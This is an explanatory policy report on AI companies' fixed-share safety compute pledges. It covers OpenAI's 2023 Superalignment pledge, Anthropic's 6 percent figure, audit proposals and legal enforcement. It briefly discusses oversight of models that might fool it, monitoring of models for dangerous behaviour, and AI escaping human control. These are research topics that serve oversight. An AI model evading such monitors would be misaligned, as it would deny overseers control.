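# Fixed-Share AI Safety Spending Commitments: Enforceability and Precedents

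## OpenAI's 20 percent pledge and what it left undefined

A fixed-share commitment is a promise or rule that a stated percentage of a resource will go to a named purpose. In artificial intelligence, the purpose is usually safety research, which aims to make AI systems less likely to cause serious harm, and the resource is either research money or compute. Compute is the processing capacity used to train, study and run AI models. It comes from specialized chips, mostly graphics processing units (GPUs), and companies often measure it in chip-hours (one chip working for one hour). AI companies ration compute internally because training new models, running experiments and serving customers all use the same chips. A well-paid research team without chips can test very little, so a promise of compute can matter more to it than a promise of money.

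Safety research competes for those chips with capabilities research, which aims to make AI systems more capable, and the two overlap. Developers train models on people's ratings of their answers partly to make the models safer, but the same training made chatbots useful enough to sell. Because safety work can produce such capability gains, called spillovers, people can dispute how much spending counts as "safety" spending.

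A percentage also needs a base. A fifth of a company's total compute, a fifth of its research compute and a fifth of the compute it owned on a particular day may be very different amounts. Whatever the base, a fixed share is an input quota, which sets how much a company must spend but not what it must achieve.

In October 2023, a week before the international AI Safety Summit in Britain, *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* (Bengio, Hinton and colleagues, 2023) urged large technology companies and public funding bodies to put "at least one-third" of their AI research and development spending into safety and ethical use. Its authors included three winners of the Turing Award, the highest prize in computing, and a Nobel laureate, according to Mukherjee's Reuters report, *Governments, firms should spend more on AI safety, top researchers say*. *Science* published the paper the following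 May.

They argued that too little AI research is on safety, citing an estimate of only 1 to 3 percent of AI publications. They said the money should pay for oversight that a capable model cannot fool, reliable behavior in unfamiliar situations, ways to understand a model's inner workings, less bias, tests for dangerous capabilities, and defenses against people who misuse AI.

Bengio and colleagues did not show how they arrived at the one-third figure. They described it as comparable to funding for capabilities, but if the rest of the budget went to capabilities, safety would get half as much. The 1 to 3 percent figure is a share of papers, not spending, so comparing the two doesn't show how far spending would have to rise. They also appealed for the one-third share without asking governments to require it. They wanted governments to require other things, such as safety cases, in which a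 developer has to show that its plans keep risks within acceptable limits.

### What OpenAI promised

OpenAI had already made its own pledge, with a smaller percentage and a much narrower purpose. On July 5, 2023, it announced a new team called Superalignment, led by Ilya Sutskever, a cofounder and the chief scientist, and Jan Leike, the head of alignment. The team aimed to work out within four years how to align AI systems much smarter than people, which means getting them to follow human intent.

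OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* (2023) contains the pledge twice, in different words. In the summary at the top, OpenAI wrote that it was starting a new team and "dedicating 20% of the compute we've secured to date to this effort". Further down, it promised the same "20% of the compute we've secured to date", this time "over the next four years" and for the problem of aligning superintelligence. Only the second version gives a timeframe. In the first, "this effort" comes right after the mention of the new team. After the second, OpenAI called the team its "chief basic research bet" but added that it expected many teams to contribute.

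The size of the promise depends most on the words "secured to date". They fix the base at July 2023, in an industry where computing capacity grows fast. But "secured" is vague. It could mean only the chips OpenAI was already using, or it could include capacity under contract for later years, which might be far larger.

Most people immediately dropped the qualifier "to date". The South China Morning Post reported that OpenAI was dedicating a fifth of the compute "it has secured over the next four years", which omits the qualifier and applies the four years to when the compute was secured. Leike, who co-wrote the announcement, wrote on social media that "20% of compute is not a small amount", and AIwire's *OpenAI Launches Alignment Initiative Aimed at Mitigating ‘Superintelligent’ AI* (2023) quoted him a day after the announcement. His remark contributed to the idea that OpenAI had pledged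 a fifth of its compute without qualification.

### What the team received

Ten months later, in May 2024, Sutskever and Leike left OpenAI, and the company disbanded the team, which then had about 25 people. Holmes reports in *Why OpenAI’s Safety Reorg Might Actually Be a Good Idea* that OpenAI said it had folded the researchers into its broader research arm. Leike wrote publicly that the team had been "sailing against the wind" and had sometimes struggled for compute.

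The fullest account of that struggle is Kahn's (2024) *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, published in Fortune a few days later, which relied on about half a dozen anonymous people familiar with the team's work. All of them said that OpenAI never gave the team anything close to 20 percent of the compute the company had secured as of July 2023. The four-year pledge apparently had no separate allocation, and the team got its chips through the ordinary company budget, which OpenAI reassesses every quarter. Between budget rounds, researchers could request "flex" compute, extra GPU capacity for new projects, but executives routinely turned the team down. Bob McGrew, the vice president of research, delivered the refusals, and the sources said that Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, was among those involved in the decisions.

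The team also did not know how much compute it had been promised. One source told Kahn that OpenAI had never set clear metrics for calculating the 20 percent. The pledge might have meant "20% each year", "5% a year" to total 20 over four years, or 1 or 2 percent a year for three years and most of the compute in the fourth.

Fortune's anonymous sources had reason to be biased, because their team had just lost its budget fights, and they disagreed about the timing. Five said that access to compute got worse after November 2023, when Sutskever voted to fire the chief executive, Sam Altman, and Altman then returned. Another said that access had been a problem from the start. But they all said that the Superalignment team did not get the promised 20 percent of compute. Leike had also complained of a shortage under his own name, and OpenAI did not respond to Fortune's request for comment.

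In July 2024 five US senators wrote to Altman to ask whether OpenAI planned to honor its commitment to dedicate 20 percent of "its computing resources" to AI safety research (Office of Senator Brian Schatz, 2024). The senators also left out the words "secured to date," so they were asking about a larger commitment than the one OpenAI had put in writing. They asked what steps OpenAI was taking, but requested the actual percentage only if OpenAI did not plan to honor the commitment.

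OpenAI replied that it would keep its promise over multiple years, in a letter signed by Jason Kwon, its chief strategy officer, NDTV reported. Kwon still measured the commitment against the computing resources that OpenAI "had secured", but he gave its purpose as AI safety in general and wrote that it "was always intended to apply to safety efforts happening across our company". Altman was less specific still in his August 1 post, which NDTV also carried. He wrote of "at least 20% of the computing resources" for safety efforts across the company, without giving a date for measuring those resources or a period for using them.

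A figure for the team's actual share of compute came out in April 2026, in a New Yorker investigation of OpenAI that drew on internal memos and notes. According to Tech Brew's summary, the magazine reported that the team got around 1 to 2 percent, on the oldest hardware. That fits what Fortune's sources had said two years before, but the same people may have talked to both publications, so the figure may not be an independent measurement. The summary also doesn't give a base for the percentage, and 1 or 2 percent of OpenAI's July 2023 compute is less than the same share of whatever it had by the spring of 2024.

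A 2026 trial did not decide whether OpenAI had kept its compute pledge. Elon Musk, a cofounder of OpenAI, had sued the company and Altman for abandoning its charitable mission by shifting from nonprofit to profit-seeking. Rosie Campbell, a former safety employee, testified about the end of the safety teams and the company's turn towards commercial products, according to Piedmont Exedra. Under cross-examination, she accepted that commercial AI products need computing power but said that it was "not necessarily needed to achieve the mission". Her reported testimony did not mention the 20 percent. The judge adopted an advisory jury's verdict and dismissed Musk's claims, according to KTVU's *Federal jury verdict sides with OpenAI's Altman over Elon Musk*.

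In August 2026, after a security incident and early signs that its next model had dangerous hacking abilities, OpenAI wrote in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it was continuing to "invest aggressively in alignment research". It gave no percentage for that research and did not mention the 2023 pledge. A month later, Anthropic did publish a safety share in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, reporting about 6 percent of research compute for one week in July. OpenAI's post also includes a 20 percent figure, but it is for monitoring models for dangerous behavior, which the company estimated takes compute equal to roughly 20 percent of the inference compute being monitored (the compute used to run models rather than train them).

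### The same 20 percent in chips

A hypothetical example shows how much the readings differ. A company has 100 chips on the day it makes its pledge. It has 100 chips in the first year, then 200, 400 and 800 in the next three, which gives it 1,500 chip-years (one chip running for one year) to use over the four years.

| | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 | Chip-years | Share of total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
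| Whole fleet | 100 | 200 | 400 | 800 | 1,500 | 100% |
| A fifth of everything | 20 | 40 | 80 | 160 | 300 | 20% |
| 20 chips reserved throughout | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 | 80 | 5.3% |
| 20 chip-years, spread evenly | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 20 | 1.3% |
| 20 chip-years, mostly at the end | 2 | 2 | 2 | 14 | 20 | 1.3% |

Someone who heard that OpenAI had pledged a fifth of its compute would expect 300 chip-years. Under the "20% each year" reading, OpenAI would reserve a fifth of its July 2023 chips for four years, which yields 80 chip-years. Under the "5% a year" reading, it would owe a fifth of what those chips can do in a single year, or 20 chip-years in total, which is a fifteenth of the 300. It could deliver all 20 by doing nothing for three years and then setting aside 2.5 percent of its fleet in the fourth.

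This may not hold if "secured" includes compute that was under contract but not yet delivered. If the company had contracted for its entire future fleet by the day of the pledge, a fifth of the compute it had "secured to date" would be the full 300 chip-years.

The age of the chips also matters, which is why the detail about the oldest hardware in the New Yorker's report is significant. Suppose every chip the company adds after the first year does three times the work of an original one. Measured in year-one chips, the fleet then does 3,700 chip-years of work over the period, and the 20 old chips reserved for safety do 80 of them. Their share falls from 5.3 percent to 2.2 percent, with no change in the number of chips.

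### Testing the claims against the wording

Critics hold that OpenAI promised the compute to the Superalignment team. The summary sentence supports this reading, and the team's own members evidently shared it. The longer sentence supports it less, because there OpenAI dedicated the compute to a problem and expected several teams to work on it. A full accounting would therefore have to include compute used for superintelligence alignment elsewhere in the company, which neither Fortune's sources nor the New Yorker's figure covers.

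OpenAI's reply to the senators errs in the other direction, by reading the pledge too broadly. The company is right that it never restricted the compute to one team. But the purpose in 2023 was the alignment of superintelligence, and Kwon and Altman replaced it with safety in general. The same 2023 announcement said the new team's work would add to OpenAI's existing work on the safety of current models, misuse, disinformation and bias. Counting that existing work towards the 20 percent would let the company fulfill the pledge by relabeling what it was already doing.

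Whether OpenAI meets its pledge could depend on whether monitoring counts as a safety effort. If 400 of the 800 chips in year four are running monitored models, the monitoring takes another 80 chips at OpenAI's estimated rate. Those chips supply 80 chip-years in that one year, as much as the 20 reserved chips supply in four. If monitoring counts, the company could meet every reading of its pledge, except the one that requires a fifth of all its compute, without running one alignment experiment. OpenAI would have some textual support for counting at least part of the monitoring, since it expected other teams' contributions to extend to "scaling them up to deployment", where "them" means new alignment methods.

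Whether OpenAI broke the pledge depends on the schedule. In the example, 1 to 2 percent of the first-year fleet is one or two chips, compared with 20 under the stricter reading and 5 under an even spread. That fits only a plan that saves most of the compute for the end. Such a plan could have made sense, because OpenAI's research strategy was to build an automated alignment researcher before using "vast amounts of compute" to scale up the work. But OpenAI would have had good reason to tell the team about such a plan, and according to Kahn's source it did not. The refusals look much more like the result of the team losing out in ordinary competition for scarce chips.

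The four years end in July 2027, so on the most lenient reading OpenAI still has time. Outsiders cannot tell whether it is on course, because OpenAI does not appear to have published the size of its July 2023 compute base, the compute that other teams have spent on alignment, or any running total. OpenAI may well have already spent the pledged amount, since a fifth of its 2023 compute is probably a small fraction of what it has now. It would then have met the pledge as written, even though the team it created to do the work was short of compute.

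### What a checkable pledge must state

An outsider could check a promise of this kind only if the company had put five things in writing.

- The base, as a quantity. The company has to give the total in chip-hours or a similar unit, correct for the difference between old and new hardware, and state whether capacity on order is included. OpenAI gave a percentage of an amount it did not disclose.
- The period, with a schedule inside it. "Over the next four years" permits almost nothing until the fourth. Yearly minimums would have given the Superalignment team something to point to in its first quarterly budget round.
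- What counts as safety. The hard cases are monitoring, safety testing of ordinary products, research with large spillovers, and work that the company was doing anyway.
- Who receives the resource. This may be one team or many, but the pledge has to settle who takes over the allocation if the company dissolves the team.
- Who may demand it. Somebody needs the right to see the figures and to insist on delivery. The Superalignment team could only file requests and the senators could only write a letter. Whatever powers OpenAI's board or a regulator might have had, the company's announcement gave nobody a claim to a single chip.

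## How a safety share can be counted, disclosed and audited

In September 2026, Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, estimated that safety accounted for about 6 percent of the AI research and development (R&D) compute it used between July 13 and July 20. OpenAI never gave this kind of figure for its 2023 pledge. Anthropic also released measurements of how much AI research its models carry out and how well it oversees its AI agents (models that carry out tasks on their own). It wrote that it expected the numbers to change if AI developers coordinated to slow down.

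The estimate leaves out much that a company could count as safety. According to *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), from the Chinese technology site IT之家, Anthropic excluded work that improves both safety and capability, as well as the compute for its safety classifiers, which are models that screen for dangerous use. It therefore called the 6 percent conservative. It also cautioned that share of compute is a poor measure of overall effort, because safety research usually needs less compute than training a frontier model. For example, a safety team could have a fifth of a company's researchers and a twentieth of its chips and still have enough of both.

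A week is also a short period to measure. Suppose a company uses 100 units of R&D compute in a week, with 6 going to safety and 40 to one large training run. If the run ends and the company moves those chips to serving customers, R&D compute falls to 60 units and safety's share rises to 10 percent, even though safety still gets only 6 units.

The 6 percent is a share of R&D compute, so converting it to a share of all compute requires knowing how much of the total goes to R&D. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) reports that, according to one frontier developer's 2026 accounts, at least 73 percent of its compute spending went to uses other than serving paying customers. Safety's share of Anthropic's total compute that week would have been about 4.4 percent if R&D took 73 percent of the total, or 3 percent if R&D took half.

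Gan also quotes a filing in which Anthropic called its compute "a single, fungible pool" that supplies its customers, its researchers and its own internal needs. On that description, no particular chips are set aside for safety research, so the company has to work out the safety share from records of what each chip did. Companies also treat money as one pool, but they have long-established accounting rules for reporting what each department spent. Compute has no comparable rules. IT之家 reported that Anthropic described its measurements as prototypes and said that comparing developers would require a common method and independent checks.

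### Logging, converting and classifying

In November 2026, the AI Futures Project, a research group that forecasts AI development, proposed verified compute allocation disclosures (VCAD). A company would regularly report how it divides its compute, and an outside auditor would check the report. VCAD is meant mainly to verify limits on capabilities research, but the same records could show whether safety research gets a promised share. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) sets out the procedure in four steps.

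The company first logs every job that runs on its chips, with the chip type, chip-hours and time. For an R&D job, it also records the owner, the code, the datasets, and any other jobs or agents that the job started. For a customer's request, it records the account, the model, the amount of text and whether the exchange later feeds into training. It also keeps a transcript, unless it has agreed not to retain that customer's data. The entry for a monitoring job points to the jobs it monitors. These links between jobs matter when AI agents do research, because one short request can set off many experiments, and an auditor needs to trace them back to their purpose.

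Next the company converts its different chips into one unit, such as the equivalent of an Nvidia H100. The conversion ratio can change the result considerably. If a company has 100 old chips and 100 new ones, and safety researchers use 20 of the old ones, their share is 6.7 percent when a new chip counts as two old ones and 4 percent when it counts as four. Both ratios might be defensible, since a new chip's advantage depends on the job. Dean and Larsen therefore want the company to publish its ratios.

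The company then sorts the jobs into capabilities and non-capabilities work, partly with AI and partly by hand. Dean and Larsen count any job with a positive effect on capabilities as capabilities work, even if it also improves safety. They admit that the category is hard to define crisply and that there are many edge cases, but they say the exact line matters little as long as a company cannot use its non-capabilities compute to make large capability gains.

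That fallback suits a limit on capabilities research better than a promise about safety. "Non-capabilities R&D" is whatever remains after the company subtracts its capabilities work, and some of it may have nothing to do with safety, such as a study of how customers use a chatbot. The strict test excludes safety research with spillovers into capabilities, which may include some of the most useful safety work. Anthropic's estimate also excludes this research, so both methods would undercount safety research in the broad sense.

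The company also estimates its idle compute, including spare machines on standby, downtime, and new racks not yet in use. Without this estimate, an auditor could not tell an idle chip from one whose work is missing from the log.

In the third step, the company publishes the result, perhaps every two weeks, along with the method, the estimated error rate and any discrepancies the auditor could not resolve. The report also describes a random sample of non-capabilities projects, for example 30, weighted by compute use. If mislabeled capabilities research makes up a tenth of the category's compute, the chance that the sample includes at least one such project is about 96 percent (1 − 0.9³⁰). If it makes up a fiftieth, the chance is about 45 percent. Readers would still have to recognize the project as capabilities research from its description.

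The last step is verification by an outside auditor, which *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* (Lifland, 2026) divides into two tasks. The auditor has to check that the compute it can see is allocated as the company claims, and that the company has no other compute.

Dean and Larsen published their proposal quickly because they consider the matter urgent. In the blog version, they write that they are "not very confident in any given detail" (Larsen and Dean, 2026).

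### One set of accounts, several safety shares

Dean and Larsen illustrate the report with sample accounts for an imaginary company.

| Use of compute | Share of all compute |
|---|---|
| Capabilities R&D | 64% |
| Serving customers | 19% |
| Serving customers, where the exchange feeds into training | 2% |
| Idle | 7% |
| Safeguard classifiers | 4% |
| Non-capabilities R&D | 4% |

Safeguard classifiers are monitors that check for misuse. If all the non-capabilities R&D is safety research, the company could truthfully report any of these safety shares:

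| What counts as safety | Base | Calculation | Safety share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research only | All compute | 4 ÷ 100 | 4% |
| Research only | Compute in use | 4 ÷ 93 | 4.3% |
| Research only | R&D compute | 4 ÷ 68 | 5.9% |
| Research and classifiers | All compute | 8 ÷ 100 | 8% |
| Research and classifiers | R&D compute plus classifiers | 8 ÷ 72 | 11.1% |

The highest figure is nearly three times the lowest, even though the company allocates its compute the same way in every case. The 5.9 percent figure most closely matches Anthropic's method, since it also uses R&D compute as the base and excludes classifiers and dual-purpose work. It nearly equals Anthropic's 6 percent, which may be deliberate or a coincidence.

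A company could report a much higher share by relaxing the strict test. If it could argue that 12 of the 64 percentage points for capabilities R&D also serve safety, it could add them to the research and the classifiers and report 20 percent of all compute. Spillovers are common, so a company could make this argument for many projects.

OpenAI's monitoring system raises the same question at a real company. It adds about 20 percent to the compute used by the work it monitors, but it covers only the riskiest work, as Constantin reported in *OpenAI’s safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead* (2026). If that work used a tenth of OpenAI's compute, monitoring it would take another 2 percent. In the sample accounts, applying the 20 percent rate to everything that serves customers would take 4.2 points, about what the classifiers already use.

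VCAD's published categories do not make clear where this monitoring belongs. Safeguard classifiers check for misuse, whereas OpenAI's monitors check for dangerous behavior by the models themselves. The monitoring plainly serves safety, but it is also part of the cost of running risky models. If OpenAI doubled its riskiest work, the monitoring would double too, and a safety share that included it could rise even if safety research did not grow. A pledge meant to fund research therefore needs a separate line for monitoring.

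### Misreporting and the margin of error

A company that wants to overstate its safety share can shrink the base or inflate the safety category. To shrink the base, it keeps some capabilities research out of the records. It might use chips that the auditor does not know about, or, as Lifland points out, have another company's AI models do the research. If the company in the sample accounts hid 20 of its 64 points of capabilities R&D, safety's share of the reported R&D compute would rise from 5.9 to 8.3 percent.

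Mislabeling is far more effective. If the company relabeled 4 points of capabilities compute as safety, the safety share of R&D compute would double to 11.8 percent, while the capabilities figure would fall from 64 to 60. Dean and Larsen warn that this can happen without deliberate deception. A manager who needs to reach a target will tend to count doubtful cases as safety, and because the category is so small, a few such cases are enough to reach it.

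Hidden compute is probably the easier of the two to detect. An auditor could compare the logged chip-hours with purchase records, leases and electricity use. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) lists the amount and allocation of compute among the things outsiders can verify now or in the near future. Wheatley's *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development* (2026) quotes Anthropic as calling compute "among the most verifiable inputs" to AI R&D. But hardware measurements mostly show the amount and type of computing. Gan notes that cloud providers can see whether a job is training a model or running one, but that telling safety research from capabilities research is harder. To tell them apart, an auditor would have to read the code, talk to the researchers, and find out whether the results ended up in the next model.

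Dean and Larsen do not consider their basic procedure robust enough to verify a slowdown, because a slowdown would give companies strong reasons to cheat. They argue that additional measures could limit the error to about 6 percent even when companies have those reasons. Their summary does not say what the 6 percent is a percentage of, so it is unclear whether such an audit could confirm a safety share of similar size.

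The audit is designed to police capabilities research, so the error most naturally means 6 percent of all the company's compute. The company could then pass off up to 6 percentage points of capabilities research as something else. The whole safety category in the sample accounts is 4 points, so all of it could be mislabeled capabilities research. If the error is instead 6 percent of R&D compute, it comes to 4.1 points, still more than the safety category. Anthropic's estimate, also 6 percent of R&D compute, would then equal the error.

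The audit could confirm the share if the error applied to each category separately, because the 4 percent would then lie between about 3.8 and 4.2 percent. But this seems the least likely interpretation. A company that mislabeled one percentage point of spending as safety instead of capabilities R&D would inflate its safety category by a quarter.

An error of 6 points would matter much less for the AI Futures Project's own plan, which would cap capabilities research at 15 percent of compute. A company that reported 15 percent could be using as much as 21 percent, still far below the 66 percent in the sample accounts (the 64 points of capabilities R&D plus the 2 that feed into training). Larger safety shares could also be audited despite the error. If a company reported 20 percent, an auditor could confirm that it had spent at least 14 percent. The company would have to report 26 percent to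 prove that it had spent 20.

In one respect, though, a minimum for safety research is easier to audit than a limit on capabilities research. To enforce a limit, an auditor must search everything the company does for work that breaks the rule, whereas to confirm a minimum, the auditor can make the company justify each job it wants to count and ignore the rest. In the sample accounts, the auditor would examine 4 units of compute rather than all 100. Hidden compute would matter little, because if the company really had 106 units, the safety share would fall only from 4 to 3.8 percent. It would not matter at all if the company had promised a fixed number of chip-hours. An audit of the safety category could therefore probably confirm even a small share, provided the auditor and the company had agreed beforehand on what counts.

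### What outside evaluators can see and publish

Some evaluators already have the access that an audit would need. Anthropic announced on October 15, 2026, in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), that a team from METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI models for dangers, now had much the same access as its own employees. Anthropic provides the six team members with equipment and workspace, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) reported that Anthropic cannot veto the team's conclusions, though it can require redactions.

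METR published its first results under this arrangement on November 5. It had spent about 11 weeks analyzing internal data and had interviewed employees, according to Chan and Huamani's Associated Press report (2026), *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*. METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier.

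METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that the evaluators were free to share their main conclusions about risk, but that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence they found most informative. Anthropic said the removed material was confidential and could help its competitors move faster. METR had the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether METR's findings depended on them, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

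Despite the redactions, METR still disagreed with Anthropic. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR accepted that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought the models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold.

Anthropic said in September that it wanted outside evaluators to monitor its new metrics, which include compute allocation. METR's November publications dealt with the speed and risks of automated research, so the 6 percent figure still appears to be supported only by Anthropic's own statement. Under the present terms, METR could probably report whether the figure was right. It might not be able to publish the chip-hours, conversion ratios or descriptions of sampled projects that would let others check its work, because Anthropic's October announcement gives compute information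 as an example of what is too commercially sensitive to share.

METR is also more independent than an ordinary auditor, who takes a fee from the company being audited. It relies on donations and accepts no payment for its evaluations, Chan and Huamani reported, although AI companies give it free use of their models. It has the expertise in AI research that an auditor needs to judge whether a project is really about safety. But tracing every chip a company owns or rents is closer to accounting, so a full VCAD audit would probably need both kinds of auditor.

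## Who could enforce a share: boards, existing law and spending mandates

An auditor can report that a company has missed its safety share but cannot make it give the safety team more chips. That takes someone with power over the company, such as its directors, a state attorney general, a court or a legislature.

### Boards and the White House Accord

Directors can already order a company to spend more on safety, and they can reverse the order at their next meeting. US courts rarely second-guess how a board divides a budget. A shareholder who thinks the company's safety researchers have too few chips therefore has little basis to sue unless the board has made a binding commitment.

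OpenAI accepted some binding terms in October 2025, when it turned its commercial arm into a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose against shareholders' returns. OpenAI's parent is a nonprofit, and the attorneys general of Delaware and California, who supervise charities, could have gone to court to stop the change but allowed it on conditions. The nonprofit kept the power to appoint and remove the company's directors, who must consider only OpenAI's mission when deciding safety and security questions. The nonprofit's Safety and Security Committee can demand safety measures, up to halting a model's release.

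The terms the attorneys general announced do not set a share of compute. The committee could still influence the share indirectly, by blocking a release until the company gives its researchers the chips to fix a particular problem. That would have done little for the Superalignment team, which worked on models that did not exist yet, so there was no release to block. If OpenAI broke the terms, the attorneys general could sue, but the suit would enforce the committee's powers, not the 20 percent pledge.

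At Anthropic, the equivalent body is the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose members have no financial stake in the company. Anthropic designed the trust in 2023 to elect a growing number of the company's directors, and eventually a majority. The trustees can replace directors who neglect safety, but they do not set the budget. A 2025 version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its rules for handling dangerous models, came closer to a spending rule by making one officer responsible for seeing that the policy had sufficient resources. "Sufficient" may be a better standard than a percentage, since it depends on what the work needs, but outsiders can't check whether it has been met.

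Anthropic is also a public benefit corporation under Delaware law, which lets shareholders sue directors who fail to balance profit against the public purpose. In a listed company, the plaintiffs need only hold shares worth $2 million between them, so even a small fund could bring a case since Anthropic's stock market listing in November 2026. The fund would probably lose, because the law protects any informed and disinterested decision that a person of sound judgment could approve. A court would have trouble finding that devoting 6 percent, or even 2 percent, of research compute to safety fails that test.

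The federal government has so far relied on voluntary promises. On September 29, 2026, President Trump and executives of six AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes four layers of oversight: controls on the models, an internal team to check the controls, an outside auditor to assess them, and an independent board committee to receive the reports and make sure the company fixes any problems. None of these layers concerns how much compute goes to safety, so a company could pass every check on its controls while spending almost nothing on safety research for future models.

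*White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) lists the deadlines the companies agreed to in December. They are to form the internal teams and hire the auditors by December 31, and to have minimum standards for the controls by January 31, 2027. There is no deadline for the auditors to finish. The promise about boards is even weaker, because the companies only "will aim" to have a committee meet by the end of January, according to the White House statement in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. As Mascellino reports, the Accord creates no new regulatory requirements, and Trump called it morally binding. A company that wanted a binding safety share could have the new committee enforce it, but the Accord has no such provision.

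### Why a pledge is hard to sue on

A promise usually becomes a contract only when someone gives something in return, and nobody paid OpenAI for its 2023 pledge. A researcher who turned down another job because of the pledge might still seek compensation for relying on it. But courts enforce such promises only when they are reasonably definite, and OpenAI didn't specify the size of the base or a yearly schedule. Even a researcher who won would most likely receive money for lost earnings, rather than chips for the safety team.

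Laws against false statements are also hard to apply, because "We will spend 20 percent" is a statement about the future, and a company that sincerely means it and later changes its mind has not lied. A plaintiff has to show that the company never intended to keep the promise. The lack of a separate allocation for the Superalignment team is some evidence of that, but the company may have expected to find the chips later. A vague pledge also helps the company, which can defend itself with whichever reading it has met.

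Consumer-protection law can cover a company's statements about its own conduct as well as its product advertisements. In *Kasky v. Nike* (2002), California's Supreme Court held that Nike's public statements about working conditions in its suppliers' factories could count as commercial speech, so Nike could be sued for false advertising. An AI company's statements about how it treats its safety researchers could be covered too. But California voters narrowed the law in 2004, and a private plaintiff must now have lost money or property because of the false statement. Few people could show that they bought a chatbot subscription because of a compute pledge.

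Public enforcers do not have to show such a loss. California's attorney general can sue for civil penalties, and the Federal Trade Commission can order a company to stop a deceptive practice if the deception would matter to a reasonable consumer. Either could act on a false claim that 20 percent of compute goes to safety, but they have no general power to order the company to devote that share to safety.

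Securities law is stricter about numbers. Investors can sue over a false statement if it was important to them, the company knew it was false or was reckless about it, and they lost money when the truth came out. For documents that register new shares for sale, such as those for Anthropic's listing, buyers generally do not have to prove that the company knew. After an explosion killed 29 miners at a Massey Energy coal mine in 2010, shareholders sued, alleging that the company had misled them about its safety record, including its injury rate. The case settled for $265 million.

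A shareholder suit over a safety share would be weaker than one over an injury rate. Congress gave listed companies a defense for forecasts and plans that come with meaningful warnings, though it does not cover statements in an initial public offering. A company that says nothing is safer still, because the US Supreme Court held in *Macquarie v. Moab* (2024) that pure silence does not violate the main antifraud rule. Shareholders also have little reason to complain about missing safety research, because using the chips for products instead may raise profits. They would probably sue only after an accident or scandal had lowered the stock price, and any damages would go to them.

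Anthropic's own filing, which Gan quotes, describes the company's compute as one interchangeable pool, meaning that the company moves chips between uses as it sees fit. An investor who read that description could hardly claim that Anthropic had promised a reserved share.

### Putting the figure in a required report

All these cases become easier if the company has to report what it spent last quarter. "Safety research used 6 percent of our R&D compute from July to September" is a statement of fact. If the company's records show 3 percent, the statement was false when the company made it, and nobody has to guess what the executives intended.

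Three states now have laws that could be used to enforce a spending share. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires the largest developers to publish and follow a safety framework explaining how they assess and manage catastrophic risks. The framework does not have to include a spending share, but if a company included one and then missed it, California's attorney general could sue for up to $1 million per violation. The same penalty applies to materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, how the company manages it, or whether the company follows its framework. Statements that were reasonable and made in good faith are exempt, which would protect a company that made an honest mistake about which jobs count as safety work.

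SB 53 also protects employees who assess or manage the risk of serious safety incidents. A company may not punish them for telling the attorney general, a federal authority or their own managers about a violation of the law. Under that rule, someone on the Superalignment team could have given the chip records to the attorney general if OpenAI's framework had included the 20 percent commitment. If the framework doesn't specify a share, missing it is not a violation, and the employee would have to show a specific and substantial danger to the public.

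New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, similarly requires developers to publish frameworks and bans false statements. Its fines reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. It has no whistleblower section, so employees depend on the state's general law against retaliation. Illinois's SB 315 is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, beginning in 2028, according to *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* by the law firm Morrison Foerster (2026). If auditors had to compare a company's conduct with its framework, they would check any compute figure in that framework every year.

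These laws have two weaknesses as a way to enforce a share. First, a company can revise its framework, and California requires only that it publish the change and its reasons within 30 days. A company that expected to miss a 20 percent target could lower it to 10 percent first. A report on past spending is much harder to rewrite. Second, the fines are small compared with the cost of compute. If a company spends $10 billion a year on compute, falling one percentage point short saves it $100 million, which is 100 times a $1 million fine.

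No developer has an incentive to volunteer a figure that creates this liability, so a legislature would have to require it. OpenAI's and Anthropic's proposals for federal law include no minimum safety share. OpenAI's *a blueprint for a federal framework* urges Congress to build on the common requirements of the three state laws. The recommendations in Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* cover published risk reports, independent evaluation, security and a government power to block dangerous deployments. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), names five principles for legislation. They include audits and "speed limits" on AI that improves itself, but not a safety share.

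Some of these ideas would still make a share easier to enforce. Anthropic wants penalties tied to a company's worldwide revenue that rise with repeated violations. A penalty of 1 percent of revenue would be $200 million for a company with $20 billion in sales, equal to the cost of two percentage points of compute in the example. The advocacy group ARI (2026) wants the federal government to hold every large developer's safety framework to minimum standards, and those standards could include a table of compute use. ARI also reports that the Trump administration already regularly prevents releases of frontier models on unspecified criteria. An administration with that informal leverage could demand a safety share immediately, but a company couldn't predict the demand or easily challenge it.

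### Proposals for a mandatory share

Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the neural networks behind modern AI, thinks companies should devote 20 to 30 percent of their computing resources to studying how AI might escape human control. In a 2024 interview reported in BNN Bloomberg's *'50-50 chance' that AI outsmarts humanity, Geoffrey Hinton says*, he doubted that any company would do this alone. But he thought requiring it of every company might be feasible. He was not sure they would object "if all of them had to do it", because it would be equally difficult for all of them.

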